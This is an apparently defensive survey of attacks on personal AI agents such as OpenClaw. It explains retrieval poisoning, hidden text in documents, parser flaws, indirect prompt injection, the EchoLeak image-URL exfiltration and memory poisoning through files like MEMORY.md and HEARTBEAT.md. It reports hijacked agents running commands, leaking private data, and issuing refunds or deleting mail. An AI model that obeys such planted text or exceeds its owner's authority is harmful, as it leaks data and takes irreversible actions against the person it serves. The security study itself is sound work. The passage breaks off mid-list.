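# Attack Surfaces of Personal AI Systems: Documents, Embeddings, Local Model Servers, Updates and Backups

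## The parts of a personal AI system and who can attack them

A personal AI system is a language model, together with its data and tools, that one person or household runs on hardware they control. The simplest kind answers questions about the owner's files. An agent is a program in which the language model also chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or sending mail. Privacy is a common reason to run a system at home, because the model can work on bank letters and medical reports without the owner sending them to a company.

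Most parts of a personal AI system are ordinary software: a file parser, a database, a small server, an updater and a backup job. Engineers have long experience of how each fails. They have less experience with a system whose parts together hold an unusually complete record of one household, and whose language model reads strangers' text in the same stream as the owner's instructions, with no reliable way to tell the two apart.

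### The path of one question

The numbers from here on describe an invented household. The owner's laptop runs a model server, a local program such as Ollama or llama.cpp that loads a model and answers requests on a network port. The laptop holds 5,000 documents, including bills, contracts and saved letters. An agent on the same machine can read and send mail and open files. Two phones, a television, a printer and sometimes a guest's laptop share the home network. A backup job copies the owner's home folder every night.

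The system processes the documents before anyone asks a question. A parser extracts the text from each document, and an indexer cuts it into chunks, passages that the system indexes as single units. The 5,000 documents yield 40,000 chunks, an average of eight each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have nearby embeddings. The embeddings go into a vector store, a database that usually keeps the chunks' text beside them.

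A searchable copy of the family's papers fits on the cheapest USB stick. At four bytes per number, one embedding takes 3,072 bytes and all 40,000 take about 123 megabytes. The household's text chunks add roughly 64 megabytes if each runs to about 1,600 characters, the size given in *Memory System*, a set of third-party notes on the code of the agent OpenClaw.

Suppose the owner asks when the boiler warranty runs out. The system embeds the question with the same embedding model and compares the result, *q*, with each stored vector, *c*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|), which approaches 1 as their directions align. The system sends the best-matching chunks, say five, to the model server along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model receives only five of the 40,000 chunks, so the answer depends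 heavily on which five rank highest.

If the owner adds "and email the installer", the agent looks up the address, writes the message and sends it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that hostile text that would only make a chatbot produce misleading output can make a tool-using agent run code or leak data.

Finally, the system records the exchange in its state files, which are the chat logs, memory, settings and credentials it keeps on disk. The backup job copies these files too. By morning, the warranty's text is in the original PDF, the vector store, the chat log, and the backup's copies of all three.

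### OpenClaw, a real system of this kind

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 and cites a count of more than 220,000 instances. Its popularity then fell, and by the time version 2.0 came out later that year, TechSpot described it as infrastructure for a smaller, more committed group, with Reddit users steering newcomers to a rival called Hermes. OpenClaw is still a useful example because it remains the system that security researchers have examined most publicly.

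The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, one long-running process that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the owner's apps connect to the gateway over WebSocket, a protocol for lasting two-way connections. The default is port 18789 on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 instead accepts connections on every network interface. Other devices can join as "nodes" and offer their camera or screen to the agent, normally after the owner approves the pairing.

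When a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the permitted tools and the installed skills, then calls a model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) traces this sequence in the code of February 2026. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that adds an ability. Wang and colleagues observe that a skill's code can run directly on the machine without the model inspecting it. The model may be a remote service or run locally, as *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) notes.

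OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files and a search index. At the start of every session, it adds text files such as SOUL.md (the agent's persona and values) and MEMORY.md (facts it has learned) to the model's input, and the agent edits them as it works. The index supports keyword and vector search and is stored in an SQLite database, a single file on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine*. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that version 2.0 also moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite.

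According to OpenClaw's memory documentation, the memory index uses OpenAI's embedding service unless the owner chooses another provider. An owner who runs a local chat model but has an OpenAI key in the settings may therefore be unknowingly sending remembered text to OpenAI in chunks.

### Attack surface, trust boundaries and kinds of loss

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put something in or get something out. In the household, these points include every document, the mailbox, the model server's port, the updater and the backup drive. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) locates OpenClaw's risks in message entry points, routing, tool execution and local storage, as well as in the model's responses.

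A trust boundary is a line between parts with different authority, where the system ought to check what crosses. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defines one boundary per gateway, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. A teenager who is allowed to message the household's agent can in effect read any mail the agent can read. The developers regard this as the intended design and tell people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

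The model is a harder case. An advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026) concerns agents that changed the gateway's settings. The original code blocked a list of forbidden changes. Version 2026.4.23 fixed this by allowing changes to only a few harmless settings, on the grounds that the model "is not a trusted principal". Yet by default the agent can run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. Snyk described the agent as asking first in January 2026, so the default may have changed, and an owner should check. A model that can run any command under the owner's account can presumably bypass the new check by editing the settings file directly.

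OpenClaw's developers criticise most agent programs as a "single trust envelope", in which one process under one user account holds the model loop, the credentials and the command shell. Their remedy is to separate a trusted gateway from isolated execution. But that isolation is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, so a fresh installation looks much like the design they criticise.

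Security work also separates three kinds of loss. Confidentiality fails when someone reads what they should not, such as the bank statements in the vector store. Integrity fails when someone alters data or behaviour, for example by planting an invoice that makes the system give the wrong account number. Availability fails when the owner can no longer use the system, because the model server has crashed or the agent has deleted the mail. A defence against one kind of loss may not protect against the others. Encrypting the backup keeps a thief from reading it but doesn't correct a false account number already inside.

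### Five attackers, by what they control

Classifying attackers by what they control is useful because a burglar and a dishonest repair shop can do the same things with a disk.

An attacker who writes a document the owner saves, or an email the owner receives, controls only the text, but needs no access to the laptop because the owner's own indexer brings that text in. One planted document of average length adds eight chunks to an index of 40,000, or 0.02 percent, and can affect the system only if retrieval picks one of those chunks or the agent opens the file. Limiting who may message the agent does not block this attack. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) notes that search results, attachments and pasted code can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can talk to the bot.

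A web page that the owner visits is in a different position, because the browser runs the page's code on the laptop itself, on the near side of the loopback address. Browsers restrict what such code can reach, but the restrictions have gaps. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, relay a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious page could hijack a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, with no browser plug-in and no action by the user. (If the agent reads the page, rather than the owner's browser loading it, the page's author is back to controlling only words.)

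The television or the guest's laptop can attack only services that listen beyond loopback. OpenClaw refuses to listen beyond loopback unless the owner has set up working authentication. Snyk warns that the agent's automatic discovery broadcasts can leak operational details to anyone nearby, so they may still reveal a target to other devices on the network.

Suppliers wrote the parser, the model server, the model file and every skill that the owner installed, and any code among these normally runs with the owner's permissions. An attacker who takes over an update channel can reach every machine that updates from it. The supplier may be an honest developer whose password was stolen, or a stranger. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that publishing on OpenClaw's skill marketplace in early 2026 required only a week-old GitHub account.

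Last, someone may have a copy of the disk, from a stolen laptop or a lost backup drive. Unless the copy is encrypted, they can read it without logging in. OpenClaw's guidance on secrets tells owners to "treat disk access as the trust boundary". The person can't change the original through the copy, but they can use any working passwords and keys they can read there to act on live accounts.

These positions also lead into one another. A document's author who persuades the agent to install a skill has become a supplier.

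*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) examines OpenClaw's code layer by layer and lists threats to file uploads, the vector store, the gateway's network settings, plugins, the state folder and the logs. The severity ratings are an analyst's judgement and aren't based on attack rates, so the list is better for finding entry points than for ranking them. The table below is a similar list for the household, with losses marked as confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A).

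| Attacker controls | Documents and vector store | Model server | Agent and its memory | Update channel | Logs and backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document's text | Adds chunks that may win retrieval (I) | Supplies part of the model's input (I); may overload it (A) | May trigger actions or lasting memories (C, I, A) | Only by way of the agent | Planted text persists in copies (I) |
| A web page the owner visits | Only through an exposed port | Can try requests to the local port (C, I, A) | Can try to take over the gateway (C, I, A) | Can offer a fake download (I) | Only by way of the agent |
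| A device on the network | Only if the database listens on the network (C, I, A) | Only if it listens beyond loopback (C, I, A) | Only if the gateway does (C, I, A) | Can tamper with unprotected downloads (I) | Can reach backups on shared storage (C, I, A) |
| Software or a model | A bad parser reads or alters everything (C, I, A) | Bad code or a bad model file (C, I, A) | A bad skill (C, I, A) | Direct control (C, I, A) | Bad backup software (C, I, A) |
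| A copy of the disk | Reads all of it (C) | Reads its settings and models (C) | Reads memory; may use stolen keys (C, I, A) | None, unless signing keys are on the disk | Reads all of it (C) |

### What the owner takes over from the cloud provider

A household that moves from a cloud assistant to a local one no longer has a provider holding its documents. This protection is complete only if every model the assistant uses is local. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, OpenClaw with a remote model sends every request and all the data it processes to the company the owner chose.

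The provider also handled security, and at home that work falls to the owner. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that combined local-first deployment with what they class as enterprise-grade security. The sample is small and the researchers defined the categories themselves, but the gap is unsurprising because a household has no security staff.

A cloud service requires everyone to log in, whereas local programs tend to treat any request from the same machine as the owner's. Kaspersky describes OpenClaw in January 2026 as granting full access to any request from the loopback address. Some owners had put the gateway behind a badly configured reverse proxy, a program that passes on outside requests, so requests from strangers on the internet appeared to be local. In an account from the same month, Snyk describes the gateway as requiring a token by default, which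 is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's description unless the two cover different setups. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, authentication applies to local connections too, though the owner can switch it off.

Monitoring is even weaker. A provider can watch for odd behaviour across many accounts, but in February 2026 Huang found that OpenClaw did not detect abnormal behaviour while it ran, so unusual tool use or data leaving the machine could go unnoticed. The logs are of limited help afterwards, because an intruder who can write to the disk can edit them.

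OpenClaw's owners each had to install security fixes, whereas a cloud company can repair its servers once for all its customers. By April 2026, according to Li and colleagues, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw, and one tracker gained nine entries in four days in March. TechSpot reports complaints through July that the gateway failed to start after updates, and Help Net Security advises a verified backup before moving to version 2.0, because sessions created after the move will not appear in an older version. Owners therefore have reasons to delay updates, and published flaws stay open until they install them.

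## How a planted document changes what the system answers

Retrieval poisoning means planting a document that the system will retrieve for chosen questions and that will change its answers. The attack needs no software flaw, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable. The system answers from whatever text ranks highest, and strangers write some of that text. A fake invoice is enough if the chunk with the false account number ranks high when the owner asks where to send the money.

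### How ranking selects the evidence

Suppose the owner asks which account to use for paying the heating company. The system scores each stored chunk by the cosine between its embedding and the question's. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 768. Let the question's embedding be (4, 3, 0), with length 5, and let the embedding of last year's genuine invoice be (2, 2, 1), with length 3. Multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 8 + 6 + 0 = 14, so the cosine is 14 / (5 × 3), or 0.933. The attacker's invoice repeats the wording of the likely question, so its embedding points in a direction closer to the question's.

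| Chunk | Embedding | Product with question | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted invoice | (8, 4, 1) | 44 | 9 | 0.978 |
| Genuine invoice | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 0.933 |
| Service contract | (6, 2, 3) | 30 | 7 | 0.857 |
| School letter | (1, 2, 2) | 10 | 3 | 0.667 |

The system sorts the chunks by score and passes the top *k* to the model. If *k* is 2, the model receives both invoices and may answer with either account number. If the attacker has planted two such chunks, they displace the genuine invoice, and the model never receives the right number.

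In the household, *k* is five, so five planted chunks that score above 0.933 would fill every place. They would make up only 0.0125 percent of the 40,000 chunks, but that small share doesn't protect the system, because a chunk's score depends only on the chunk and the question. A large index helps only if it holds genuine chunks that score higher than the planted ones.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the shortlisted chunks after comparing them more closely with the question, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A well-made planted chunk can still rank highly, because the reranker also scores chunks by relevance and the planted chunk is highly relevant to the question.

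### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which reports the founding experiment, sets two conditions for a planted text. The system must retrieve the text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

The method meets the conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that states the false answer plausibly. The second is a copy of the target question, which matches the question as closely as any text can. The attacker needs no access to the database, the embedding model or the answering model.

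Comparison attacks showed why both the copied question and the false passage matter. On one collection, planting the question alone got the text retrieved every time but produced the false answer in only 3 percent of cases. A string optimised to force the false answer was never retrieved and succeeded in 2 percent of cases. A plausible false passage can be enough without the copied question, since it succeeded in 69 percent of cases on the same collection and every time on another.

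Zou and colleagues used three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each. They planted five texts per question, about 0.0002 percent of the smallest collection, and the system retrieved five texts to answer each question. Without access to the embedding model, the attack produced the chosen false answer for 88 to 99 percent of questions across eight language models. The planted texts surfaced for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an owner who tries out a poisoned system with everyday questions would probably notice nothing.

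The PoisonedRAG experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because its five planted texts can fill all five retrieval places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead of five, success on one collection fell to 41 percent. That is still high when only about a tenth of the texts were planted, but many of the other 45 may not have addressed the question. A private archive is often more vulnerable. The household's boiler warranty may appear in only one chunk, so two planted chunks would outnumber it.

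A more serious weakness of these attacks is that real systems cut documents into chunks, and people don't phrase questions as the attacker expects. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested earlier attacks on a system that split documents into chunks of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and retrieved three passages per question. The answers came from models of about 8 billion parameters, which many laptops can run. With one of those models, the best earlier attack succeeded on 54 percent of the questions. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 percent.

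The same researchers then trained a small model to write planted text that survives this treatment. During training, they cut each text at a random point, rewarded the model if either half still worked, and tested the text against several wordings of the question. Planting a single text, 31 words long on average, succeeded on 88 percent of questions, and the success rate fell by only 7 percent when the wording changed. With a reranker, the success rate was still 78 percent. The attack worked about as well on answering models not used in the training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

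The 2024 success rates overstate what a crude attack achieves against a normal installation, but the 2026 results show that a careful attacker can regain most of the lost success rate with one planted text. Both teams used public question sets, whereas an outsider has to guess what a particular family will ask. Some questions are easy to guess, since most households will at some point ask for an account number, a due date or a cancellation period.

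### How planted text gets in and stays out of sight

Planted text enters the index through the owner's everyday habits. The owner saves a tradesman's quote from an email attachment, or a web page about boiler faults. A sports club keeps its papers in a shared folder, and a notes app syncs whatever a family member pasted into a phone. Shared folders carry an extra risk because another member can change a document after the owner has read it, and the indexer will pick up the new version.

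Someone who reads a document before saving it can still miss planted text, because a person sees the rendered page and the parser reads the stored text. *PhantomLint* (2025) catalogues ways to make the two differ in PDFs and web pages. The text can be white on white, fully transparent, outside the visible page area or under an image. PDF also has a drawing mode that keeps letters in the file without displaying them. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that a parser extracting plain text usually discards the position, colour and drawing mode that would show the text was hidden.

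Office files offer still more places to hide text, because they store text, layout and display rules in separate parts. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 kinds of location where at least one read text that a person would not see. In 12 other kinds, at least one extractor dropped text that a person would see, such as a footer with a safety limit.

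Some of the attacks hide no text. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 under a number format that displays $1,000, which is a normal way to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000. In October 2026, Li tried five such attacks on eight commercial assistants and coding agents, and the systems returned the false reading without a warning in 64 percent of 400 trials.

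The way the file was parsed affected the answers more than the choice of model. When Li gave three current models the same extracted text, all three returned the attacker's version every time. Coding agents that unpacked the file and inspected its parts did much better than those that relied on a standard extractor, even though one of the agents that unpacked it used a smaller model.

In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by working from the file format's specification. They confirmed 21 constructions that display one fact in Microsoft Office but pass a different one to an extractor. Four commercial model services returned the hidden fact in 48 to 76 percent of trials. They also surveyed sixteen popular open-source projects and found that the default loaders rely mostly on affected extractors, so a home system built from such parts is probably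 exposed too.

These attacks change what the model treats as fact. Hidden text can also contain instructions that make an agent act, which the next section covers.

### When the document attacks the parser

A parser opens files from strangers, and a flaw in it can do damage before a model processes any text. Attias (2026), in *DESTRUCTURED*, describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-64712, in the Unstructured library. Open WebUI, a popular interface for local models, uses this library by default to read documents. The flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

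The flaw was in how the library handled saved Outlook messages. To read an attachment, the library first wrote it to a temporary folder under its original name, which the message's creator chose. If that name contained steps up the folder tree, the library could write the attachment outside the temporary folder and overwrite any file it had permission to change. One possible target is the list of keys that allow remote login to the machine. In the household, saving one such message to the indexed folder could be enough to trigger the overwrite.

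Unstructured released a fix, version 0.18.18, nine days after the report. It did not publish the details until February 2026, almost three months later, because large customers were still upgrading. During those months, a household that had not happened to update had no warning that it needed to.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44022* describes a 2026 flaw in Docling, another common parser. A crafted document in LaTeX, a typesetting format, could make Docling copy private files from the machine into the converted text. A personal system then adds that text to its vector store, where a later question might retrieve a password. An owner who never uses LaTeX can safely refuse such files, and running the parser under an account with few permissions limits the harm from future flaws of either kind.

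### Controlling what enters the index

An allowlist admits documents only from chosen sources, such as the bank, the energy supplier and the owner's scanner. It blocks all unknown senders, including a new plumber sending a first invoice. Provenance labels are less restrictive, since the system only records where each document came from and shows that to the model or the owner. The import step has to create this record, because an attacker can write any sender's name inside a document.

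Neither method has been tested much. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, added a trust score for each source to their own filter, but every source in their data was either wholly honest or wholly hostile, so they do not count the result as evidence of detection. An attacker who knows about the allowlist would take over a trusted sender's mailbox or write to a shared folder already on it. Even so, a short allowlist for payment details seems worth the lost convenience, because the genuine sources are few and the owner knows them.

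Handling hidden text requires a parser that reproduces what a person would see. Li's Prism does this for Office files. It works out visibility and number formats from the file itself in about half a millisecond per document. When position on the page matters, it renders the document with two programs and has a vision model read the images, which takes about 12 seconds. Processing all of the household's 5,000 documents this way would be a one-time job of almost 17 hours. Most Word files and spreadsheets don't need rendering, but nearly all presentations do.

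Prism restored the visible version in all five original attacks, and its faster part did so in 28 further variants. Used only as a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. At that rate, the household would have about 130 documents to look at. Flagging every file with hidden content would produce far more to check, since Li found hidden text in 7 percent of ordinary Word documents and speaker notes in 71 percent of presentations. The drawback is lost accuracy, because the system can no longer answer from speaker notes or hidden rows that the owner wanted it to read.

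An attacker who knows how Prism works can look for text that is technically visible. Letters half a point high got past the faster part and past a version of the renderer that read the rendered PDF's text layer instead of its image. Li has not yet tested the image-reading version on such text.

Household archives consist largely of PDFs, for which the evidence is thinner. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested a detector that uses both a PDF's structure and its text, and it correctly classified 95.9 percent of a balanced test set. But the files were single-page and program-generated, and the researchers say the result does not establish real-world robustness. For saved web pages, the test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) takes a simpler approach, removing hidden elements, off-screen elements and zero-width characters before indexing.

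Rendering can also be risky because a renderer may run code. The security company Rapid7 lists a flaw in Docling's optional web-page renderer that let an untrusted page run scripts and contact other services on the network. Version 2.91.0 fixed it. A renderer that handles untrusted files should have no network access. Rendering doesn't help against the fake invoice, because its false account number is visible.

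### Filtering what retrieval returns

Other defences look for signs of planting among the retrieved passages, but the obvious ones fail. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, and the attack succeeded just as often because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is, also did little because the planted texts read normally.

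Papers on later filters reported far better results, but Kumar and Sahaym found a reason to doubt them. In at least eight of 21 published evaluations, the planted text contained the target question word for word, so a filter could succeed by detecting the copy. Kumar and Sahaym ran seven published filters on PoisonedRAG's own passages, then deleted the copied question and ran the filters again. The system still retrieved 93 percent of the shortened passages.

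| Filter | What it removes | Planted passages missed, question copied | Planted passages missed, copy deleted | Genuine passages removed, copy deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unpredictable wording | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Duplicate filter | Exact and near copies | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| DRS | Embeddings that deviate in unusual directions | 85.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| RAGuard | Uneven wording or unusual similarity to the question | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
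| RAGDefender | Passages that closely resemble one another | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Tight clusters of passages | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Passages outside the largest set free of contradictions | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% |

TrustRAG's clustering looks the most promising, but it discarded 66.5 percent of the genuine passages in a collection of financial reports. A household's monthly bills also closely resemble one another, so it might discard many of those too. On medical texts, padding the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words raised its miss rate from zero to 82.7 percent. A clustering filter would probably also have no cluster to find if only one passage were planted, as in *Confundo*. These figures come from 40 questions per collection and one embedding model, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the shifts.

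Kumar and Sahaym also attacked their own filter. Their attacker could try up to 500 variations of each document and learn each time whether it had passed, and 97.7 percent of the documents got through. An outsider can't normally see what a household's filter lets in. But if the owner uses a publicly available filter, the attacker can install the same one and test documents against it.

Rewording the question before retrieval requires fewer resources and helps a little. It lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97 to 87 percent on one collection. Hu and colleagues reworded both the question and the retrieved passages, which lowered their attack's success rate only from 88 to 81 percent.

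### Answering from each passage separately

A different approach limits the influence of planted text after it has been retrieved. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes the best-known version, RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers, so one planted passage cannot affect the answers drawn from the others. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that some methods of this kind have a mathematical guarantee that the answer will withstand a stated number of planted passages.

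Voting across passages works only when the genuine passages that answer the question outnumber the planted ones. In a simple vote over the household's five passages, four genuine passages with the right account number outvote one planted passage with a false number. If only one genuine passage mentions the account and three are about other things, a single planted passage forces a tie and a second would win the vote. ReliabilityRAG's poor result in the table probably has the same cause, since the five planted passages agreed with one another. ReliabilityRAG removed 38.8 percent of the genuine passages and kept most of the planted ones.

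The laptop also has to run the model at least five times per question, and the system can no longer answer some legitimate questions. If the receipt gives the boiler's purchase date and the warranty gives only its length in years, the model needs both passages to work out when the cover ends, but it reads each one separately. Reading passages separately should also stop an attack that *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) uses as a test, in which a planted passage produces the false answer only when the model combines it with a genuine one. That paper compares answers with and without planted text, and with and without the defence, because a system can avoid the attacker's answer and still fail to give the right one.

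An attacker who knows that the system votes will plant more passages, or choose questions on which the archive has little to say. Stacking defences doesn't necessarily stop attackers from adapting. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a layered design that an attacker could evade just by reading its specification. *Protection Is Not One Event* finds more generally that attackers who adapt to a defence routinely defeat it, even when it had seemed to work.

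### Showing the owner the source

The household can also set the system to show the passages behind each answer. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* includes a strict form of this, in which the model may answer only from quoted text with a citation. This makes answers easier to check but rules out some that need calculation or inference.

A source link is most useful when it opens the original page as a person would see it, along with the sender and the date of arrival. If the quoted sentence isn't on that page, the text was hidden. A link that shows only the extracted text would include the hidden sentence without showing that it was hidden. Li notes that the Office attacks can work without fooling a reader who compares the displayed file with the model's answer. They do most harm when one person inspects the file and another acts on the answer.

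False statements in visible text are harder to catch this way, because an attacker can copy a supplier's letterhead, and a citation may make the false answer look better supported. The document's arrival date can still help. If an account number appears only in an invoice from last Tuesday, and three years of older bills give a different one, it is worth calling the supplier before paying, using a phone number from an old paper bill rather than from the assistant.

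## How document text takes control of an agent and its memory

An attacker who plants text in a document can misinform the model that reads it, and can also direct its actions if it can send mail or run commands. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when companies had just begun connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

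### Why the model has no firm boundary

Before each step, the agent program assembles one long text from the developer's rules, the owner's request, the conversation so far and any tool output. Markers show where each part begins, and the model predicts a continuation from the whole text. Developers train models to give the owner's words more authority than a web page's, but this is only a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces.

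Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express a successful injection as a near-equality. Let *I* be the instructions, *D* the data and *A* the attacker's text, which arrives as part of the data:

LLM(*I*, *D* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*)

The model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been among the instructions.

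Their paper is mainly about a second attack, which forges data and gives no orders. An email reaches the model as a record that mixes trusted fields *T*, such as the sender's address supplied by the mail service, with untrusted fields *U*, such as the body. The attacker writes an imitation of another record inside the body, and the model reads it as genuine:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

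In the household, one email could appear to the model as two, the second apparently from the bank. Forged records in JSON, a common data format, still worked against GPT-5.2 in 36 to 43 percent of tests when several wrong or similar characters replaced the correct punctuation. An ordinary parser would have treated these records as plain text. The agent still does the task the owner set, but with the attacker's details, so a defence that looks for suspicious orders would miss the attack.

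### From a web page to a tool call

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, February 2026) demonstrated how text on a web page can take control of an agent. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and OpenClaw fetched the page and added its text to the model's input. The page contained an instruction to run an installation command, along with an imitation of the markers that OpenClaw uses to set off the model's own reasoning. The model called the tool that runs commands, and OpenClaw ran the command without asking the user. From then on, the attackers' script could do anything the user could do.

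The same text could reach the household's agent when the agent opens a PDF about boiler faults or when the system retrieves a chunk of that PDF.

### EchoLeak: theft without a click

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The company Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak its user's data (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

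The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. It was long and had headings on many subjects that employees ask about, so many different questions could lead Copilot to retrieve it. When the recipient later asked about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image.

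Two more safeguards should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address passed to it. The browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, and the request carried the secret to the attacker. In the email, the attacker had also asked the recipient not to mention it, so Copilot didn't cite the email in its answer.

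"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published in June. Nobody found evidence of real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity score as 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5.

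Copilot had no tool for sending mail, but the data still leaked through a remote image. A local chat window that loads remote images can leak data the same way, even if the model itself has no network access. Turning off remote images blocks that route with little inconvenience to the household.

In a post with the same title as Ravia's, the developer Simon Willison sees EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. He calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The household's agent has all three. Removing its ability to send data out would prevent theft, but an injected instruction could still delete files or alter the agent's memory.

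### Why closing the session does not end the attack

A model keeps nothing from a conversation after the session closes, but an agent writes notes to disk and reads them later. Memory poisoning means getting harmful content into that memory so that it affects later sessions. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a test assistant that had a simple store for notes. An injected instruction made the assistant save part of the attack. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and then the attack resumed.

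McCauley and colleagues used the same weakness in OpenClaw. Their script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of recurring tasks. This file is included in the model's input in every new session, and the agent acts on it every 30 minutes by default. The added instructions were to check the researchers' server for new tasks and carry them out. In another demonstration, an injection changed the agent's saved memories without running a script, and the agent wrote only in capitals in all later chats.

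A less conspicuous change would do more damage. Suppose an email falsely says that the heating company has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number to MEMORY.md. The owner deletes the email. Three months later, the owner asks the agent to pay the bill, and the agent takes the number from its own notes, possibly with no sender or date attached. To clean up, the owner has to find the note and anything else the agent changed because of it. Restoring a backup made after the agent saved the note would bring it back.

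### Companies that plant memories for advertising

Ordinary companies already try to poison assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

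Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. Several concerned health or financial advice. Website owners can get free, ready-made code for the buttons, marketed as a way to appear in more AI answers. Microsoft notes that many of the sites have public comments, and an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat its comments the same way.

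These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many of them changed an assistant's memory. It says the effect varied by product and over time. The buttons it describes open cloud assistants, so most would not reach a local agent. But a document or web page can contain the same sentence as hidden text, which Microsoft lists as another route.

### *Your Agent, Their Asset*: poisoning a live OpenClaw

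Wang and colleagues, in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how much damage poisoned state does. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode). Six of their 12 scenarios leaked private data, such as a passport scan or psychiatric notes. The other six did something hard to undo, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting mail.

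Each attack had two steps. The researchers first planted something in the agent's lasting state, then sent an innocent-sounding request that would set off the harm, usually in a new session. They poisoned three kinds of state separately:

- **Knowledge** is what the agent has learned. One false entry in MEMORY.md described batch refunds as a habit of the owner's, and a request for "the usual refund pass" then set them off. Half of the knowledge cases planted the claim in the current conversation instead of the file.
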